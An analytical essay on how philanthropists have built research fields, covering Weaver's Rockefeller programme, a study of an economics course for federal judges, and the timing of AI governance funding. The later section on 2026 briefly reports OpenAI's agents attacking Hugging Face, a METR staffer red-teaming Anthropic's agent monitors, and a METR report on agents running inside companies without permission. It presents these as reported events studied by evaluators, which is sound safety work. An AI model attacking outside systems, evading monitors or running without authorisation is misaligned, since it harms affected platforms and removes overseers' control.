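People who want the new AI fortunes to fund whole fields often look to science for a model. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, recommends that the OpenAI Foundation follow Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. For about two decades, Weaver spent roughly 80% of the division's budget on research that used the tools of physics and chemistry to study living things. He named the field molecular biology in 1938. According to FreakTakes, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes awarded for molecular biology by 1965 went to people the foundation had funded, on average about twenty years earlier. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly".

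*The Management of Science* (Kohler 1976), which draws on the Rockefeller Foundation's archives, gives a less heroic account. Reformers in genetics and embryology were already promoting the use of physics and chemistry to study life. Rockefeller's charities had also spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments, so many of the laboratories Weaver needed already existed.

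Weaver's narrow focus was not entirely his choice. He defended it for years, and FreakTakes attributes it to courage, but his first plan, in 1932, also covered the earth sciences, mathematics and the structure of matter. The foundation's president cut most of that, and the Depression forced further cuts. Kohler thinks these limits helped, because they removed projects that would probably have distracted Weaver.

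Weaver was also more wary of undeveloped fields than his admirers suggest. Biophysics had few university posts and no agreed set of problems, and in 1938 the foundation was unwilling to pay for the professorships, laboratories and training the field needed. He preferred biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had good laboratories and a record of results. The new part was combining these subjects with techniques from physics.

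The Nobel Prizes are weaker evidence than they look, because Rockefeller was one of the largest funders of academic science and its officers sought out the best researchers. If 60% of the leading scientists in these fields would have had Rockefeller money anyway, about 11 of the 18 prizes would have gone to its grantees even if the grants had made no difference. Weaver admitted in 1936 that a considerable part of the money had produced more research without changing its nature.

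Kohler still credits Weaver with changing biochemistry. The Rockefeller Foundation paid to build some of the first American ultracentrifuges, machines that separate large molecules by spinning them very fast, and to train young biochemists in new techniques. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, government and industry had begun funding the work on a larger scale by the 1950s, and Weaver planned the foundation's move into agriculture.

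Some of today's disputes also arose at Rockefeller. The trustees worried that outsiders would accuse them of dictating the course of science. In 1934 one trustee, Ernest Hopkins, complained that the foundation was investing too much in a distant future that civilisation might never reach, and he wanted much of the money spent on studying crime. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led that year's review of the foundation's work, defended the research programmes. Without his support, Weaver's long-term work might have produced no results.

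### Cryonics and nanotechnology

Donors sustained two other fields for decades with little result. One is cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Companies had frozen only about 250 people by the time Muehlhauser wrote. The other is molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. When the American government launched a large nanotechnology programme, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field, and supported more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

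The simplest explanation is that neither idea may be workable. Muehlhauser suspected that the advocates had also made things worse for themselves by courting the public before doing much technical work and by being dismissive of scientists in the closest fields, who reacted badly. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living tissue) barred cryonicists from their professional society, threatened to boycott the only firm that sold suitable storage vessels, and asked the California board that regulated funeral directors to investigate. The cryonicist was hardly neutral, and Muehlhauser was very unsure how much the quarrel mattered.

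The example is still useful to a funder because scientists in neighbouring fields review papers, train students and advise governments. A donor can pay for a new field's staff and conferences but can't make those scientists take the field seriously.

### Environmentalism

Environmentalism grew quickly even though no donor directed it. Foundations gave start-up money to almost every American environmental organisation founded in the 1960s and early 1970s, but the largest later got most of their money from members and small donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. When Gallup asked people which national problems deserved more government attention, the share choosing air and water pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970.

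One of the environmental movement's greatest legal victories was partly luck. Senator Henry Jackson conceived the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and the main environmental groups had almost nothing to do with it. The final text nearly omitted a vague passage requiring federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of their projects. Environmentalists later noticed that they could sue agencies whose reports were missing or inadequate, and the courts interpreted the passage broadly.

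The story gives some support to funding organisations before knowing what they will do. Nobody could have planned for that passage, but someone had to notice its value and have lawyers ready to use it. Environmental groups slowed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline by going to court, partly over the government's report on its environmental effects. The delay alarmed the California Chamber of Commerce, which then helped start the Pacific Legal Foundation. So the environmentalists' success helped create an opponent, and a funder estimating the value of a new field should allow for that.

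### Why the record looks better than it is

Successful fields leave behind journals, retired professors and institutions, so people write their histories. Suppose philanthropists tried to build 100 fields and 20 of them flourished. Historians might write about 16 of the successes and only 8 of the 80 failures. Someone who read all 24 histories would conclude that field-building works two times in three, although only one attempt in five succeeded.

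Muehlhauser chose his cases partly for the quality of their sources, so his claim that field-building "often" works could be badly overstated. Including cryonics and nanotechnology reduces this bias only a little, because both lasted for decades and attracted wide publicity. A programme that a foundation closes after four years may leave only a file. Rockefeller itself dropped a programme in "human biology" after a reorganisation in 1928, and abandoned the earth sciences in 1934 after a few small grants. Kohler mentions these programmes because they explain how Weaver came to do something else.

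A fairer study would start with programmes that funders listed before they knew the results. A researcher could, for example, take every new programme that a dozen large foundations announced between 1965 and 1975 and find out what had become of each twenty years later. Foundations publish annual reports, so the study would mostly take time. A funder planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new field could easily afford it.

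The cases also resemble AI governance less than they did when Muehlhauser chose them. In 2016 he was thinking of a tiny research field, and bioethics in 1969 was a good match. AI governance now has fellowships, think tanks and laws that call for auditors. It may have more in common with geriatrics, the more expensive case, which was already a field in the early 1980s but needed to grow.

### Copying methods and copying organisations

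Muehlhauser's finding that the obvious methods often work can be reconciled with Teles's warning against making "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations. Muehlhauser was writing about general methods, such as fellowships and conferences, which can serve almost any subject. The Federalist Society, however, was a remedy for the isolation of conservative law students. Students interested in AI policy have their own difficulties, but they probably no longer lack peers who share their interest.

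Teles did draw some general lessons from the conservative donors, who admitted failure, supported new organisations when the old ones wouldn't change, and spread their bets while learning from the results. Weaver also spread his bets, even though he concentrated on one theme, by dividing the money among many laboratories in America and Europe. A funder of AI governance could do the same by choosing one problem, such as how to test advanced models, and paying several competing groups to work on it.

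The conservative donors also relied more on their judgement of people than on measured results. They knew the founders they backed, listened to others in the movement and accepted goals that were hard to measure. This is nearly the opposite of the published scoring system that Jason Green-Lowe wants for AI grants. The donors' approach worked partly because they had time to discover their mistakes. Philanthropy Daily cites Teles's observation that the heads of the main conservative foundations stayed in office for decades. A grant officer who leaves after three years may never learn whether her judgement was good. However long she stays, this approach also puts applicants she doesn't know at a disadvantage.

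The Horowitz report would be the easiest part of this history to imitate. A donor could pay a knowledgeable critic who doesn't want a grant to review everything it has funded in AI governance, and send the review to other funders. Open Philanthropy never published an explanation for renewing CSET's funding after CSET's founder left. Such a reviewer might have supplied one, or advised against the grant.

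### Which conditions hold for AI governance

The table gives a rough judgement, based on these histories, of whether each field had three conditions that could have affected its growth.

| Field | Had established experts left a gap? | Did rich interests stand to gain? | Were neighbouring experts hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Yes, in the United States | Not obviously | Many doctors were annoyed |
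| Geriatrics | Partly; there were too few specialists | Not obviously | No sign of it |
| Conservative legal movement | No | Yes | Yes, in many law schools |
| Molecular biology | Partly; biologists made little use of physics | Not obviously | A few were sceptical |
| Environmentalism | Not clearly | No; many businesses stood to lose | No sign of it |
| Cryonics and nanotechnology | No | Not obviously | Yes |

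No single condition decided the outcome. Conservative lawyers overcame hostile professors with the help of rich backers, and environmentalists overcame business opposition with the help of public support. Cryonics and nanotechnology faced hostility from neighbouring fields and had no comparable support. With so few cases, this pattern is only suggestive, but a funder could look for a similar source of support when a new field faces opposition.

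AI governance has part of the gap that bioethics had. The Illinois audit law doesn't define the expertise it requires, and the federal testing centre is small. But American doctors left medical ethics to others, while AI companies employ their own safety researchers, publish policies and lobby for and against bills. The companies would be glad for officials to treat them as the authorities. They may therefore act more like the European doctors, who kept control of medical ethics, than like the American ones.

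This would also limit what money can achieve. Bioethics was cheap to build because hardly anyone was competing for the job. The top of Muehlhauser's range for its early funding is perhaps $120 million at today's prices. Coefficient Giving committed almost three times as much to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 alone.

The second condition is mostly unfavourable. Muehlhauser's most striking case of an idea with rich backers is neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation and limited government. It grew from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 into the leading economic doctrine in Britain and America by about 1980. Its founders planned for the long term and were lucky, but Muehlhauser thought it might have succeeded mainly because its policies benefited large companies and their owners, who paid to spread them. He doubted the same strategy would work as well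 for ideas without such backers.

Rules for AI would cost some of the world's richest companies money, but the industry is not united against them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law, and people with AI fortunes pay for much of the field. Environmentalism shows that a movement can win against business interests, but it had hundreds of thousands of paying members. Many Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI, yet the main AI governance organisations still depend on a few large donors. A funder following the example of environmentalism would spend more on turning that worry into membership, which is closer to what the campaigners want.

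Hostility from neighbouring experts is a smaller problem for AI governance than it was for nanotechnology. Chemists doubted that Drexler's machines could exist, whereas critics such as Deborah Raji mostly object that AI governance funders worry about the wrong harms. People can settle that dispute by working on both sets of harms, and a funder could help by paying for joint projects. It would also be wise to avoid the nanotechnologists' habit of belittling the people whose support they needed.

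Hostility from the government is harder to deal with. Under Reagan, membership of the Federalist Society helped a lawyer get a job. AI governance specialists had a similar advantage under Biden, but under Trump an expert can lose a job for having worked for the wrong employer, as Collin Burns apparently did.

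## Whether training professionals changes their decisions: US federal judges

A donor who helps a field grow still depends on officials to act on what its experts know. Training those officials might make them more likely to do so, but researchers can rarely test this because most officials leave no public record of their individual decisions. US federal judges do leave such a record, their courts assign cases largely at random, and almost half of the judges took the same economics course between 1976 and 1999.

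*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, estimated how the course changed federal judges' decisions. The manuscript (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) gives the estimates in detail.

### Henry Manne's course

Manne, a law professor, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976 at the Law and Economics Center, then part of the University of Miami. Companies and pro-business foundations paid for much of it. Manne wrote to eleven large companies, stressing the importance of antitrust law, and each sent $10,000. By 1980 the center had 105 corporate donors, including Exxon, Ford and AT&T, according to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*. These companies often had cases in the federal courts. Most of the judges quoted in a 1980 Washington Post article said they hadn't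 known about the corporate money.

The course lasted three weeks at first and later two. The center paid for the judges to stay at a beach hotel and invited their families. The New York Times described a class of 19 judges who studied six days a week, sometimes from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. They covered about a semester of university economics, including supply and demand, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and some basic statistics.

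The lecturers included conservatives, such as Milton Friedman, and liberals, such as Paul Samuelson, but Manne gave the liberals safer subjects. Samuelson usually talked about personal investing, and Orley Ashenfelter explained how to predict the quality of wine from the weather, then held a tasting. Armen Alchian, by contrast, told the judges that he would not clean the air of Los Angeles even if he could do it by magic, because rents would rise for poor black tenants who were already used to the smog.

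Judges appointed by both parties praised the course, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice. Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the lecturers had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, but he credited them with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

### How the study separates the course from the judges

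Judges who wanted to study economics may have differed from other judges even before the course, so Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after it. Because the courts were becoming more conservative in these years, they also compared each judge's change with that of colleagues on the same court who attended at other times.

Suppose a judge votes against government agencies in 50% of cases before the course and 70% afterwards. Over the same years, a colleague who hasn't yet attended goes from 50% to 58%. The course's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points.

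The study excludes judges who never attended the course, because their language and voting were already following different trends. This makes the comparison fairer, but the study can't show how judges with no interest in the course would have responded. Long-term effects are also hard to estimate, because the colleagues used for comparison eventually took the course too.

A judge might also have signed up because his views were already changing. The admissions rule reduced this problem. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and Manne's center admitted judges in the order they applied and moved the rest to later sessions. A judge who became interested in economics in 1980 might therefore have had to wait until 1981 or 1982 for a place. Manne chose this rule partly to avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges whom particular donors wanted to influence.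 Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend than Democratic ones, but a judge's party didn't predict the year he attended, though older judges tended to go earlier.

The study checks the timing with event-study graphs, which show the difference between judges who attended and the comparison judges in each year before and after the course. If the method is sound, the difference should stay close to zero before attendance and jump afterwards. A difference that is already rising before the course suggests that the judges would have changed anyway.

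The graphs for economic language and prison sentences look roughly as they should. The graph for votes against agencies is less convincing because, in three of its four versions, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended. This earlier trend disappears when the authors adjust for each judge's own trend or for how many colleagues had attended, and the effect remains. But they concede that some judges may have enrolled because they were already becoming more conservative.

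Trained judges' decisions could also have changed, even if their views had not, if they had received different kinds of cases than their colleagues. The study avoids this problem because federal appeals courts assign nearly all cases at random to panels of three judges. Other researchers have found departures from random assignment in four of the courts, but the main results hold without those four.

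### What changed after the course

The table gives the main estimates, which mostly cover the five or six years on either side of attendance. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | 0.36 standard deviations more | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 percentage points more | 3 to 29 |
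| Convicted defendants sent to prison | 6 percentage points more | 1 to 12 |
| Length of sentences | 20% longer | 0% to 43% |

The authors measured language with software that scores how close an opinion's wording is to terms such as "efficiency", "costs" and "markets". The effect was larger before 1987, when such ideas were newer to the courts. Judges didn't use more statistical language after the course, so they seem to have learned to argue like economists but not to test those arguments with data.

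The estimate for agency votes is probably too high. Judges in the full sample voted against these agencies 87% of the time, and future attenders did so about four percentage points less often than judges who never attended. If attenders started at roughly 83%, the estimated 16-point rise would have them voting against the agencies about 99% of the time.

The agency result also depends on how the authors weight the votes. They count each year of a judge's work equally, whether she heard two such cases or twenty. When they count every vote equally, the short-term effect disappears, and the effect on language becomes too small to distinguish from zero. They explain this partly by rising caseloads, which give more weight to later years, when the course made less difference.

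The result on prison is more robust. It holds when the weights change, and the estimate falls only to about 4 points when the comparison includes judges who never attended. But one statistical test couldn't rule out that an uneven trend before the course produced the result. The evidence on sentence length is weaker, since the range only just reaches zero and the estimate falls to about 8% when the analysis covers all the available years. Sentencing guidelines left judges less freedom over sentence length in this period, so a small effect would not be surprising.

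These effects lasted at least a few years, although exactly how long is unclear. The increase in economic language was clear for three years after the course and the increase in prison sentences for two. The estimate for agency votes is about as large when it includes all later years, but it has the weaknesses already described.

### Whether the ideas spread to colleagues

Because the courts form panels at random, judges who never took the course sometimes sat with colleagues who had. In 1981 Irving Kaufman, who had not taken it, wrote a long explanation of marginal cost in an opinion about a telephone monopoly. Charles Brieant, who sat on the same panel, had taken it in 1979. Kaufman may have learned the economics from Brieant, but he could also have learned it from the lawyers' briefs or a clerk.

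In a 2017 working paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu found that judges used more economic language after exposure to trained colleagues. A later version, from the Toulouse School of Economics, made the same claim about judges who had not attended the training.

The 2024 manuscript doesn't support the idea that the training's effects spread to colleagues who didn't attend. This time the test was whether judges changed as more of their colleagues on the same court took the course. The manuscript estimates that going from no trained colleagues to all trained colleagues would increase a never-attending judge's use of economic language by 0.13 standard deviations, with a range from −0.10 to 0.36. It also finds no effect among judges on the same panel. Some spread is still possible, but a funder who expects trained officials to teach their colleagues can't rely on this study.

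### Results that changed between drafts

Other findings changed too. The table compares claims in the working papers with the 2024 manuscript. The Intercept reported the figures for 2018.

| Claim | Working papers | 2024 manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| More votes against agencies | About 5 points (2018) | 16 points |
| Longer sentences | 7% on average (2018); 20% after 2005 (2017) | 20%, but possibly zero |
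| Weaker enforcement of antitrust law | Some evidence (2022) | No clear effect |
| Spread to colleagues | Yes (2017) | Little evidence |
| Share of the courts' conservative shift due to the course | 28–42% (2018) | About 10% |

The 20% figure in the 2017 paper, which amounted to ten extra months in prison, refers to sentences after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom over sentencing in *United States v. Booker* (2005). The course had ended by then, so the authors couldn't compare the same judges before and after attending. They could only compare attenders with other judges, who may have differed for other reasons. The 2024 manuscript leaves this result out.

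Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) also listed weaker antitrust enforcement among their main findings, but warned that this result depended on the method. The later estimate is close to zero and very imprecise, with only 313 votes in the short-term sample.

The 10% figure is also uncertain. The authors estimate that the course made judges 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in economic cases. About 40% of appeals judges attended, so the average rise across all appeals judges was 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, or a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting since the mid-1970s. But the 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the course could have contributed nothing, or more than a third of the rise.

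### Good or bad influence

The study supports the claim that a short course for people with power can change their decisions for years. It can't show that the changes were good, because that depends on whether the agencies had been overreaching and whether judges had been too lenient, and people disagree about both.

There is a little evidence on the quality of the judges' work. Ash and colleagues cite Baye and Wright, who found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. However, later judges didn't cite the attendees' opinions more often after the course.

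Companies gave money to the judges' course because of antitrust law, but there is no clear sign that they got the rulings they wanted. Criminal law was a small part of the teaching, yet trained judges may have sent about six more of every 100 people they convicted to prison. AI governance funders and course designers who worry about doing harm should allow for the possibility that officials will apply what they learn to subjects the teachers barely mentioned.

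Critics of private funding treat the study as a warning. The Intercept compared the course with a Heritage Foundation academy for law clerks, which had just closed after public criticism, and concluded that this kind of indoctrination works. In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative* presents the results as the return on a small part of conservative spending on legal education.

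The judges' decisions moved in a direction that many of Manne's donors probably liked, even though admission was open to all judges and he didn't tell them how to rule. A policy like Horizon's of not selecting people for their views would not have prevented this. Judges would also have found the influence hard to notice, because the lecturers were respected economists teaching mostly standard material.

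The study doesn't show that private money was the cause, because a government course with the same lecturers and reading list might have changed decisions just as much. Naidu told The Intercept that a course taught in 2018 would have led to different policy views, because economics had changed while judges kept the version from the 1970s. Who chooses the syllabus may therefore matter more than who pays, although donors can influence the syllabus through whom they fund.

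### From judges to AI policy

Federal judges have life tenure, so they can use what they learn for decades, and nobody can dismiss them for changing their minds. Horizon fellows have short placements, and officials who stay in government must answer to superiors and voters. However, training can probably change decisions without life tenure. Ash and colleagues mention an experiment in which Brazilian mayors changed their policies after learning about research results, and a study in which utility regulators set prices closer to standard financial theory after a course in finance.

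A course on AI would differ more in its subject matter. Manne's lecturers disagreed about politics but could teach the same theory of supply and demand. AI specialists agree on much less, so the content of a course would depend much more on who taught it. The technical part would also go out of date within a few years.

Judges also decide cases themselves, whereas fellows usually advise someone else. If training makes a fellow 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a measure, and her office follows her advice one time in four, the office becomes only 4 points more likely to back the measure. In AI governance, the closest equivalent to the judges' training is probably GovAI's part-time course in Washington, since some participants make decisions themselves.

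Some of the effect of Manne's course may also have come from what followed it. The center mailed material to former students, invited them to workshops and offered advanced courses that only they could take. Republican appointees who had attended were more likely than their colleagues to join the Federalist Society. A funder who pays only for two weeks of classes might get a smaller effect.

A lottery would be easier to accept for a short AI course than for a fellowship, because the organisers wouldn't have to turn anyone away. If 60 suitable officials applied for a course with 20 places, the organisers could run it in spring, autumn and the following spring, and draw lots to decide who attended when. They could then compare officials who had taken the course with those still waiting. Officials don't publish opinions as judges do, so the organisers would have to collect other evidence, such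 as the questions officials draft for hearings and the changes they propose to bills.

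## Whether institutions can be built in the time available

Manne's judges had decades to use what they learned, but a funder who founds an AI think tank in 2026 can't count on having that long. The think tank may still be hiring staff in 2028, and governments and companies could make their most important decisions about AI that year.

### When an organisation overtakes direct work

Suppose a funder can spend the same sum in 2026 in one of two ways. It can buy 10 units of useful work immediately, such as finished policy papers, or it can found an organisation that produces nothing for two years and then 2.5 units a year, with other donors paying the running costs. The organisation would reach 10 units in 2032, after four productive years. If the important decisions are made in 2028, it will have contributed nothing by then, but if they are made in 2035, it will have contributed 17.5 units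 over seven productive years.

The table varies the start-up time. Direct work is worth 10 units in every column.

| Start-up time | Year it draws level | Units by 2028 | Units by 2032 | Units by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2031 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 2 years | 2032 | 0 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 4 years | 2034 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |

Each extra year of preparation delays the break-even by a year. Running costs can delay it more. If the first funder has to pay them from the third year on, and that money would otherwise have bought 1.25 units of direct work a year, the organisation adds a net total of only 1.25 units a year and doesn't break even until 2036.

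So far, a unit of work has counted the same whenever it is done. But a week of advice during a crisis may be worth more than months of work done three years earlier, because officials are listening and know what they have to decide. Suppose work done in the year of the decision counts four times as much. The organisation's first productive year is then worth 10 units if the decision falls in that year, so it catches up after three years instead of six. It contributes 25 units to a decision in 2035, but still nothing to one in 2028.

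If a funder doesn't know whether the decisions will fall in 2028 or 2035, founding the organisation is better when the chance of 2035 is above 57% (10 ÷ 17.5). With the bonus for readiness, a 40% chance is enough.

The funder could also wait and hire experts when a decision approaches, but that works only if experts are available. If every government and AI company wants the same few dozen people in the same month, spending more then will mostly raise their fees.

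### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, expects an "automated coder" within a few years. An automated coder is an AI system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

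If the important decisions coincided with the arrival of an automated coder in 2029, the organisation with a two-year start-up would have produced 2.5 units by then, or 10 with the bonus for readiness. If the decisions came in 2050, it would have produced 55 units without the bonus.

The forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, partly because AI could write all of a company's software and still be worse than a good lawyer at legal work. The panel's 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Taken at face value, the two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

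Neither group forecasts when governments will act. Illinois and California passed their laws on AI audits in 2026, before either milestone. States can revise such laws repeatedly, so a think tank that is too late for the first version may help with a later one. This is somewhat reassuring for funders of slow projects, but it assumes there will be time for revision. An automated coder might speed up AI research so much that the early rules matter most.

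Long AI timelines don't automatically favour capacity-building. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2045. The AI safety community would have 20 more years to gather money and understanding, but it might then lack good ways to spend the money because the field had become crowded or the most important work had moved to China. An organisation founded in 2026 would also be less valuable in that scenario, since others would have had plenty of time to found something similar.

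### How funders and field-builders have responded

In March 2026 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had. He noted that new models were reaching benchmarks faster than most experts and experienced forecasters had expected, which is a reason to treat the panel's estimate of 2050 with caution. Coefficient had put Claire Zabel in charge of preparing for AGI to arrive soon. It had also changed its approval process for one large set of technical safety grants so that staff could make them faster.

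Berger described a choice for Coefficient between giving more to existing grantees and helping to create organisations that could use much larger sums later. New organisations take far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar at first, but in Coefficient's experience they can achieve more eventually. Some of its teams would therefore concentrate on organisations that might grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, and Berger was willing to let AI giving grow slowly in 2026 if that helped later growth. Coefficient didn't have to choose, since it now expects to commit over $1 billion this year. But the plan to build up organisations for later makes sense only if many important decisions are made after 2028.

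One of his grantmakers makes a stronger case for recruitment in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Coefficient's capacity-building team, which now works mostly on AI, has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The grantmaker thinks many people METR, Redwood Research, GovAI and similar organisations are now hiring could do more good by founding or joining groups that bring others into the field. Someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles her lifetime contribution.

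Recruiting others adds less to a researcher's work when timelines are short. Suppose a researcher spends one year recruiting a friend, who then needs a year of training. If the key decisions are three years away, she does two years of work and he does one, which equals the three years she could have worked alone. If the decisions are five years away, she does four years and he does three, for a total of seven instead of five. If there is a 50% chance that the friend would have joined anyway, recruiting him breaks even at four years instead of three.

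The length of training therefore matters, and people who discussed the article online disagreed about it. One expected that perhaps half of those who start in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and said they would already spend less on beginners. Others replied that most of the value lies outside research and that the objection applies much less to policy work. One of them had seen many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year, and thought short timelines made only programmes for much younger people much less valuable.

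The evidence for the one-year figure is mostly anecdotal. In the team's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked in the field or were likely to, 60% named a programme the team had funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. But some respondents came through organisations that do capacity-building, and respondents knew which funder was running the survey. The published results also don't show how long anyone took to become useful.

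*we need unhobbled donors* argues that new organisations also need time to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies. This may take years, which money can't easily replace. The article urges existing donors to spend early, because new donors may not be ready before the critical period. It considers giving too soon a minor mistake by comparison. That comparison is too confident where a grant might do harm, but it is more persuasive for organisations whose value depends on their reputation, such as those that check AI companies' claims about safety.

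### Who could respond in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The attack tested whether AI governance organisations were ready. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, reported on the agents' behaviour. METR contributed only two employees and a contractor, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

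Demand for outside evaluators and auditors then rose sharply. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. A voluntary White House accord also encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Illinois will require audits starting in January 2028.

A group founded after the attack would have had about six weeks to prepare for the investigation, while METR had four years. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022. It was part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, until it became independent in December 2023. METR's *Updates* page records new support in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, through which groups of donors fund large projects.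 Redwood was running courses in machine learning by 2022.

Before the attack, METR had also practised the kind of work it would do afterwards. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. In May it published a report on the risk that agents inside AI companies could start running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models for this work, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). These relationships would have been hard to build in six weeks, even with ample funding.

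The table compares three of the organisations that have since sent people into AI companies.

| Organisation | Origin | Who has paid for it | Role inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Formed in 2022 | Donors | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| Apollo Research | Started in 2023 | Philanthropists, for its start-up costs | Six people at OpenAI for four months |
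| Faculty | A business owned by Accenture | Anthropic, for this work | Tests of safeguards and model behaviour at Anthropic |

METR may also have got better terms because of its track record. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. METR has the highest, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise them in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest level and needs approval to publish. METR had published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, whereas SecureBio had completed one pilot review. But SecureBio's stricter terms may also be due to its work on chemical and biological weapons, where a company has better reasons to control what outsiders publish.

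Several kinds of funding helped create Apollo. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, began part-time research on AI safety in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In early 2023 he paused his doctorate and joined the MATS training programme, where he developed a research plan and met some of Apollo's first staff. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Philanthropists then funded its launch. Apollo was founded four years after Coefficient first funded MATS in 2019, and its team joined OpenAI three years after that.

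Supporters of individual grants, networks and organisations can each claim some of the credit. But Coefficient's grantmaker chose the example because it had turned out well, and most small grants of 2019 surely led to nothing comparable. The 2026 test has a similar bias, since it leaves out organisations that closed before anyone needed them. It also concerns technical evaluators, so a funder can learn less from it about policy think tanks. GovAI, for example, still had only five people in its American policy research team after ten years.

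### Where staff and access ran short

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic make up more than 12% of its workforce. If it put six people in each of five companies, it would have fewer than 20 left to run the organisation, develop new tests and investigate the next accident. METR also signed an agreement with OpenAI on 16 November, as did Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the supply of evaluators was "not robust enough right now".

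An organisation founded today that took two years to set up would open in late 2028, after the first compulsory audits in Illinois had begun. Existing groups can expand faster. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well AI does the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. Funders who care about the Illinois deadline should probably expand existing organisations.

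More staff would not remove the limits on what outside evaluators can see and publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

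Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Donors can pay for more evaluators, but a company's staff need legal protection to feel safe speaking to them.

### How much money is coming

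The field may soon have far more money. Anthropic has listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving.

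Most of this will probably go to other causes. In July, for instance, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work. But if AI safety received only 5% of Ransohoff's estimate, it would gain about $1.85 billion a year, roughly doubling what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

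The figures depend heavily on share prices. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, about a third of its value at the listing. The value could fall as quickly as it rose. Transformer also quotes David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy. He says very rich people tend to give little at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's employees to keep their promises eventually.

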